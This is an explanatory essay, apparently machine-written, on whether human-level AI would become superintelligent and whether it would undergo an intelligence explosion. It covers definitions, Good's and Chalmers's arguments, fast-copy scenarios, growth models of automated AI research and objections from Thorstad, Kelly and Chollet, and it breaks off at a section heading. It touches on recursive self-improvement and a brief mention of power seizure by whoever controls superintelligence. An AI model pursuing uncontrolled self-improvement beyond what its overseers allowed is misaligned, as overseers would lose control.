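# Would human-level AI become superintelligent, and would augmenting human intelligence with AI do good?

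## What do human-level AI, superintelligence and collective intelligence mean?

Human-level AI means an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning, writing and learning a new job. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), to distinguish it from programs that do one thing well, like playing chess. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of these tasks. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems through the interaction of its members. Firms, laboratories and Wikipedia all depend on it.

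People disagree about whether an AI that matches humans would go on to far surpass them. They also disagree about whether AI connected to billions of people could make humanity as a whole better at solving problems, and whether that would be good. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some arises because people use the same words for different thresholds.

### Which humans, and at which tasks?

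Many definitions of human-level AI refer to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two: a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, and a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. A system could meet one definition but not the other, since a few well-paid professions may account for a large share of the economic value. Another approach draws on psychology to divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests written for people to score an AI on each.

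In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected that the scheme allows only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general". They proposed five degrees, with the highest reserved for systems that can do every human cognitive task.

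A more basic objection is that "human" is not a fixed point of comparison. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools, so "at the level of a human" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this argument and adds that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, because they do well on the range of tasks that their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right, but a sociological comparison is enough for asking whether machines would overtake people, provided the question specifies which people and when.

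*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines human-level AI as AI that performs about as well as the median person alive today on most cognitive tasks.

### How far above people is "super"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because Bostrom did not regard them as intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they do many other things worse than one person; the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

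The definition needs a small change because in some domains it is impossible to be much better than humans. For example, a superintelligence cannot beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky therefore requires performance that is either well beyond all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did. Their superintelligence outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts, not just the best individual, on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, which raises the human standard. Without a limit on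 tools, people could "match" any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

Behind both bars lies the idea that intelligence comes in degrees. Genewein and colleagues ground it in a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised, which scores an agent π by its performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every task μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in task μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task, so simple tasks carry more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can compute K for every task, so its use here is conceptual. The scale is continuous and nothing in the formula singles out the human level, so people have chosen where on it to place "human-level" and "super".

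Whether human-level AI would become superintelligent depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. For example, an AI somewhat better than the best specialist in every field would meet Bostrom's definition on a generous reading of "much smarter". But it may still fall well short of what a whole research field can do in a decade, in which case it wouldn't meet the DeepMind definition.

Somebody could run a million fast copies of an AI with ordinary human ability. Bostrom's 1998 wording might not count them as a superintelligence, since the copies could resemble a company more than a mind. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar but allow more kinds of system to meet it. They accept that a superintelligence could consist of millions of instances, and they find it hard to deny that human-level systems running in such numbers, each orders of magnitude faster than today, would qualify.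 If copies count, the step from human-level to superintelligent could be largely a matter of hardware and organisation. Otherwise, somebody or something has to design a better mind, which is the subject of the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about self-improving machines.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom later relaxed the view that only a single mind could count as a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of his later book, summarises three possible forms of superintelligence.

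A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times normal speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Einstein's calibre appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such scientists alive at once.

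A quality superintelligence can think in ways that people cannot, though it may be no faster than a person. A chimpanzee could not follow a written proof even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees. An intellect that surpassed ours in the way ours surpasses a chimpanzee's would be a quality superintelligence.

The forms suit different work. Speed helps most on tasks with a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. More minds help when people can split a task into parts and check the parts separately. Quality matters for problems that cannot be split this way, and Bostrom suspects that no number of ordinary minds could solve some of these. In the long run the distinction may matter less, because an intellect of any one form could develop the technology to build the others.

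MegaEarth is the least secure of the examples. One participant in the reading group pointed out that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts. The same participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The counts are too informal to show whether this explanation is right, but either way, a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times the results.

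### Collective intelligence is more than averaging

Collective intelligence is easily confused with the "wisdom of crowds", in which a group's average guess can be accurate even though its members learn nothing from one another. Suppose a hundred people privately guess how many sweets are in a jar, and someone averages the guesses. If their errors are independent and not biased in one direction, most of the errors cancel. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers, so the average of a hundred guesses is typically about ten times closer than a single guess.

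Collective intelligence in the stricter sense arises from interaction. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes it as what a group achieves when its members work towards a common goal, respond to one another and adapt as conditions change. Surgical teams and editors who correct each other's drafts are examples. Cui and Yasseri concede that the literature does not draw the boundary cleanly, since some studies of crowds also let people see each other's guesses.

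Groups, like individuals, also seem to differ in general ability. Cui and Yasseri review evidence for a "c-factor", a single quantity that predicts how well a group performs across a wide range of tasks. It correlates with the members' social sensitivity, how evenly they share the talking, and the proportion of women in the group, but not strongly with the members' average intelligence or that of the most intelligent member. These correlations do not prove that sharing the talking more evenly would make a group smarter, but they suggest that giving every member a clever AI assistant might not make the group smarter if the assistants don't improve how the members interact.

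### Where AI stands in December 2026

More than a billion people use AI, and the best systems now outperform human experts in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Outside mathematics, AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

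The same kind of system has trouble with things people do every day. Genewein and colleagues list learning continually from experience, robust planning, and very long tasks in which much of the earlier material stays relevant. AI is also worse at open-ended research, where nobody has posed the problem in advance, than at clearly stated problems with checkable answers.

Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and it makes the arrival of human-level AI hard to date. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models across a range of cognitive abilities, with 100% as human level. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now outdated, scored 27% and 57%. But a system could score 100% in nine of ten domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory. It would average 90%, yet it could not hold down most jobs. Someone who judges by the average will therefore announce human-level AI well before someone who judges by the weakest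 ability. *A Definition of AGI* leans towards the second view, comparing a mind to an engine held back by its worst components.

Workarounds further complicate judging whether an AI is human-level. Developers can use one of a system's strengths to cover for a weakness. For example, they can have a system that cannot remember its past work reread a long record of it. Whether that counts as memory depends on what people want to use the system for. Definitions of AGI also keep shifting as machines master new skills, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

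If AI's weakest abilities are the last to reach the level of the median person, it will fairly clearly be far better than people at many other things by then. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first human-level systems. There may never be a time when an AI is simply as good as a person, and it will already be partway to superintelligence when it qualifies as human-level.

### Replacing people or augmenting them

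Augmentation means using AI to extend what people can think and do, alone or together, rather than to replace them. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, foresaw a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He counted language, methods and training among the means, as well as machines.

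Either of the two can involve a person, and the same AI could serve in both. Licklider already knew of systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever the machine could not. They were there "more to help than to be helped". Engelbart's imagined architect, by contrast, is helped by the machine. He tries out a building on a screen, the computer works out that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings, and he decides what to do about it.

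How long augmentation stays worthwhile depends on whether human-level AI would become superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider but set aside a very demanding definition of superintelligence, under which a system must perform as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Until AI reaches that point, people still add something. Licklider expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, but only after a "fairly long interim" of joint work. He guessed that people might have fifteen years to make use of the partnership, though he allowed that it could be ten or five hundred. If the interim is short, better human thinking may matter only for a while.

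Augmentation may matter a great deal during that period. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) urged people to pursue every promising way of raising individual and collective intelligence, and also warned that human brains might cease to be the main seat of intelligence on Earth. The advice and the warning are consistent if augmentation is a way to cope with that change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, including new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the task of using AI to improve rather than distort how society forms its beliefs. A society that reasons better has a better chance of meeting the other challenges too, if its members are also motivated to act on what they judge to be right.

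Augmentation could also shorten the time available. Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers, taking the quickest gains first and using them to pursue the next ones. Programmers and researchers who think better with AI can build better AI sooner.

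## Why might a human-level AI go on to become superintelligent?

There are two main arguments that a human-level AI would become superintelligent. One is that an AI able to do AI research could design a better AI, which could design an even better one. The other is that people can copy software and speed it up, so a single human-level AI would soon become a large, fast workforce. Several well-known objections apply only to the first argument.

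### Machines that design better machines

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic version of the design argument, which people usually date to 1965. In numbered form it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
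4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses people, so it doesn't explain how a machine that merely matches them would get there. Good also left step 4 more or less unargued. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill both gaps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His version is:

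1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Soon after" means within decades, and every step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people or the AI systems themselves might not want to build a successor.

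His case for premise 2 is that people will probably create AI by a method they can easily improve. Some ways of making human-level minds, such as biological reproduction or copying a brain, wouldn't produce cleverer minds even if they were done better. But developers constantly improve machine learning, the method that produced today's AI. Premise 2 could still fail if human intelligence were close to the highest possible, but it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit.

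### The premise that carries the weight

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose each AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and this enables it to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again. After 49 generations, the latest system is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the first 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. No system is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than those people, however many generations follow. The first step is the same in both cases, so we could not tell which case we were in from seeing one AI build a slightly better AI.

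Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and yet much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. The example shows that talent can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of AI systems.

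Chalmers can fall back on the much weaker claim that the thesis holds for at least one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, but even this claim needs evidence.

### Many fast copies

According to the copying argument, an AI could become superintelligent without being redesigned. A developer can copy an AI exactly, including whatever it has learned on the job, whereas people have to teach each new researcher for years. The developer can run the copies on as many computers as it can afford. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can pool what they learn. Each can work on different cases, and the developer can average the resulting changes to their internal settings and apply the average to every copy.

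Here is an example, with deliberately round numbers. Assume that:

- a developer runs 100,000 copies of an AI, each as good as a trained expert in some field;
- each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and works all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works 2,000;
- the copies lose no time to coordination.

Each copy then does about 44 years of human work in a year, and together they do about 4.4 million. The DeepMind standard for superintelligence was to beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 person-years of work, which the copies would finish in 25 days.

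In practice, some steps have to wait for others. If the experts' project contained a chain of reasoning that took the full ten years, extra copies would not shorten it, but their speed would cut it to 83 days, still well under a year. If one of the ten years went on experiments that nobody can speed up, however, the copies would need more than fourteen months and would miss the target.

In Bostrom's terms, the result is mainly a collective superintelligence, with some extra speed. Ten times human speed is modest compared with the ten thousand times in his example. The result is not a quality superintelligence, because nothing in this scenario gives any copy a new way of thinking.

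The first human-level systems may be too expensive to run in such numbers, but probably not for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then rounding down. At that rate, a developer that could run 1,000 copies could run 100,000 two years later.

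If this were a forecast, I would trust the coordination assumption least. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the lead of four chess masters. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the players' brains combined badly because human speech is slow. AI copies could exchange far more information, but they would also tend to share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical systems can gain what human groups gain from having different specialists. Still, if coordination wasted 90% of the copies' effort, the example's 25 days would only become 250.

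Faster AI might also speed up the development of faster computers, an idea that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, after which the designers run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and all later doublings fit within four years of the start. Physical limits would end this long before speed became infinite, and faster designers would not make chip factories run faster. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other.

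### Four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers can follow several at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power. So far, performance has often improved along fairly regular curves with scaling. The main uncertainty is whether further scaling would improve ability smoothly, in jumps, or with diminishing returns. Computing power alone is not enough. Strong chess programs, for example, win because they are good at choosing which moves to examine, since no computer could examine them all. Developers may also run out of high-quality human text later this decade, in which case AI would have to learn more from simulations and from its own output.

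A new paradigm would be a more radical change in how AI works. Developers now train a large network mostly on material that people produced, refine it, and then freeze its settings. They are already trying to add missing abilities such as continual learning, but Genewein and colleagues count this as an evolution of the current approach. A new paradigm might involve a different kind of hardware, or systems that learn from the start by acting in the world. The main uncertainty is that nobody can forecast such a discovery or the obstacles it would bring.

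Superintelligence could also come from a collective of AI agents, organised like a company or trading in a market. Such a company might need few layers of management, because an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every worker. The main uncertainty is how abilities emerge when many agents interact, which researchers understand poorly. This route could work even if individual systems never got far beyond human level, for instance because AI trained on human concepts was bad at forming new ones.

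The last route is recursive improvement, where AI contributes to the research that produces better AI. Good imagined a machine that would do this by designing its successor, but Genewein and colleagues include two other mechanisms. AI can produce better training data. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, without a change to its basic design. Groups of AI agents can also specialise, which frees resources they can use to grow and specialise further. The main uncertainty is whether improvement would accelerate or stall, since there is no precedent on which to base a forecast.

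Only recursive improvement would produce Good's intelligence explosion. If that improvement stalled, AI could still become superintelligent by the other three routes, though it would probably take longer.

### Thorstad: growth does not last

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require very fast growth to continue for a long time, and fast growth usually stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

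Thorstad expects AI progress to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and firms kept up the pace of progress only by spending far more. Thorstad also cites bottlenecks and physical limits, which matter most for how fast self-improvement could go.

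Genewein and colleagues reply that AI changes the supply of researchers. An eighteenfold increase in human researchers took decades, but a developer could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply by comparing research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder to catch no matter who is fishing. But research output need not fall if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of new discoveries.

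Thorstad's other main evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible.

How bad this looks depends on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. That doesn't prove that intelligence grew exponentially, because odds of winning don't measure intelligence either. Chalmers noted that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. It would be better to ask what an AI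 could do after a given amount of improvement than how many times more intelligent it had become.

Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. This weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion, but not the argument for superintelligence. He accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The example of the 100,000 copies doesn't depend on growth in intelligence, since the copies never become more intelligent.

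### Kelly: intelligence is not one dimension

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a deeper objection, which would rule out superintelligence however slowly AI improved. He argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to be equally varied, and better than us in many ways but never in all of them, because every design involves trade-offs.

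However, neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion requires a single scale of intelligence. If one system is better than people at physics, programming, persuasion and everything else on a long list, it surpasses them whatever weight we give to each item. Chalmers restated his argument for an explosion using only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about and that tend to rise with it. If better programmers build still better programmers and can also build better scientists, both abilities could increase rapidly without anyone defining "intelligence". Abilities may not be linked in this way, though, and Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

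Kelly is right about trade-offs, but they don't rule out an AI that surpasses people. A general system may well lose to a specialised one at every task. It could still beat people at all of them, because people are also generalists, and each person has only one brain while an AI can use a building full of computers. It could also call on the specialised systems when it needed them.

Kelly also asks why we should assume that the limit of intelligence is far above our level and not at it. A limit at our level would rule out a quality superintelligence. But he offers no evidence that we are at the limit, and his own list of possible minds includes one like ours but faster, and one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn. He would call such minds "extra-human" instead of superhuman, but the difference might not matter much to anyone who had to compete with them.

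His most useful point is about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No amount of thought about existing papers will reveal how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments. This limits how much a superintelligence could achieve and how fast, though it doesn't count against one existing. Waiting for experiments is also what took the copies past their one-year target.

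### Chollet: intelligence needs an environment and a culture

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He holds that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, and he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. MIRI quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

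MIRI's reply is that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, and the real world does. Take a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Another, due to Laplace, starts with no opinion and learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. It works well for a coin of any bias, so it is more general than the fixed rule. But it can never detect that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. Some learners are therefore more general than others in our world, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people are the most general possible.

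Chollet mainly argues that a brain achieves little by itself. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would not do much better than a smart person in the same surroundings.

The comparison with high-IQ people is weak because all human brains have much the same size and design. We can learn little from the differences between them about a mind that runs a thousand times faster. MIRI asks why the same reasoning would not show that humans could never far outdo chimpanzees. It also points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days without studying any human games. But Go is an easy case because it has exact rules and a computer can play itself any number of times. To learn biology this way, a system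 would need a perfect simulation of a cell.

Culture is probably less of an obstacle for AI than contact with the world, since AI already learns from a large part of what people have written. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) accepts that minds develop together with their bodies and surroundings, but treats this as a way to build better AI. AI systems already act on the internet and run some automated laboratories, though people still design the experiments.

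Chollet expects "civilization as a whole" to create superhuman AI by slowly accumulating tools and knowledge, but he denies that such an AI could then create something greater than itself, any more than a single person can. So his objection is mostly to an intelligence explosion, and above all to the idea of one isolated mind rewriting itself. The objection is weaker against a large population of AI systems that share their knowledge, build their own tools and run experiments, because such a population would have much of what Chollet says a civilisation provides.

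## Would AI self-improvement keep accelerating or slow down?

Once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, every advance makes the research workforce larger or faster. But advances also use up the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more work. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Economists already had a model for comparing the two effects, because human research works in much the same way.

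### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them do the same work, and they all have to coordinate. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

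The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth of A falls as A rises. Technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially. Jones's explanation is that technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way to add it to the model. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power that developers devote to AI research. If AI does all of this research, and does it as well as people, the amount of labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

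dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, and we can call it k. The equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

A grows exponentially when the growth exponent r is exactly 1. Its percentage growth rate falls over time if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1. Since r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, growth accelerates if the extra labour from each advance more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next.

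Small differences in β matter a great deal. Here is how A grows if it starts at 1, with λ = 0.7 and k = 1 per year:

| Year | β = 1.2 (r = 0.5) | β = 0.7 (r = 1) | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

The last column follows the formula A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5), which goes to infinity at t = 5. After one year, the three cases are still so close that a rough measurement might not distinguish them. After four years, the highest is about 350 times the lowest.

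### Estimates of the returns to research

Empirical studies usually report the ratio λ/β, which many of them also call r. I'll call it the returns to research. It has the same threshold, since λ/β is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. In the table it is about 0.6, 1 and 1.4.

*GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25 for software, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that covered areas such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes that study's evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. All three estimates are above the threshold, but two of the 90% intervals extend well below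 it, one down to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast AI would improve if these estimates held after full automation. They average the estimates across subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

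The timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is impossible in Jones's model. With the values in the last column of the table, which have almost the same ratio but a smaller difference, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years. That is still very fast, but the 17 months shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

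The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains counted as research progress may have come from more computing power. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also measure how efficiently AI can be trained, whereas the number of AI workers depends on how efficiently it can be run.

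The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that λ would not stay constant as the workforce grew. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make and test some changes before they can design others. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and combining work improve. The standard result holds if the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or growth may stay exponential. Nobody has good estimates of how fast it would rise.

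### Every cycle takes time

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. Exponential growth can describe the early spread of a disease very well, even though the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. Similarly, a curve that goes to infinity could fit AI progress over a large range and then stop fitting. Because the curve here reaches infinity in year five, it must stop fitting before then.

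The equation leaves out the time each full cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation assumes that every tiny gain helps with research immediately, but developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help.

Suppose developers in the last column of the table could use their gains only once every three months. A would then reach about 200 after four years instead of 3,125, and about 2,400 after five years instead of infinity. It would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

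Ord proves a general result about this. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite; and
- A eventually passes every finite level if the cycles go on forever.

If the sum is infinite, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many cycles finish by some finite date, and A grows without limit by then unless it levels off.

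Solomonoff's example of faster and faster computers meets both conditions. Its cycles take two years, then one, then a half, and so on, which adds up to four years. But cycles can shrink towards zero and still take infinite time in total. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, A would stay finite at every date, even if each cycle multiplied it by 2^A. If the nth cycle instead took 1/n^1.01 years, the total time would be finite, and A would become infinite even if the nth cycle added only 1/n. So whether there is a singularity depends almost entirely on how fast the cycles get shorter, rather than on how much each one achieves.

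Generation times are very unlikely to shrink in this way. Some cycles take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, but Ord expects the gains from these to run out quickly if nothing else about the AI improves. A new technology for making chips can take decades, and better initial training takes months. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much a model could improve that way.

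Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. After a year, capability would be about 310 times its starting level, but it would be finite at every date.

Ord thinks growth could well accelerate while AI shortens each cycle of self-improvement, then settle into a much faster exponential once the cycles can get no shorter, and finally level off. For example, if each cycle doubled A, and developers cut the cycle from a year to a month, growth would rise from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year. Self-improvement therefore wouldn't necessarily be slow or safe without a singularity. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

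*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an improvement in AI helps with research only after a delay. More money or computing power can speed up self-improvement, but the length of the development cycle limits how much. Acceleration can also be temporary in the model, since research may eventually get harder faster than AI can compensate.

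A measured growth exponent above 1 is therefore some evidence of an explosion, but not proof that one is under way. The exponent could change, and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will reach a singularity. He recommends that regulators consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### More workers or better ones?

The standard model is mainly about efficiency. As A rises, developers can run more AI workers on the same computers, but the workers don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

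But the model also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion would require fast enough progress on both. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit the pace of research. Developers would have to spread the same computers across more tasks if only capability improved.

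Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research, and growth accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That share depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. In the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, an explosion never occurs, while in the 20% with the fastest, it occurs 85% of the time.

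The 49% is best read as a sign of how little we know. It also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

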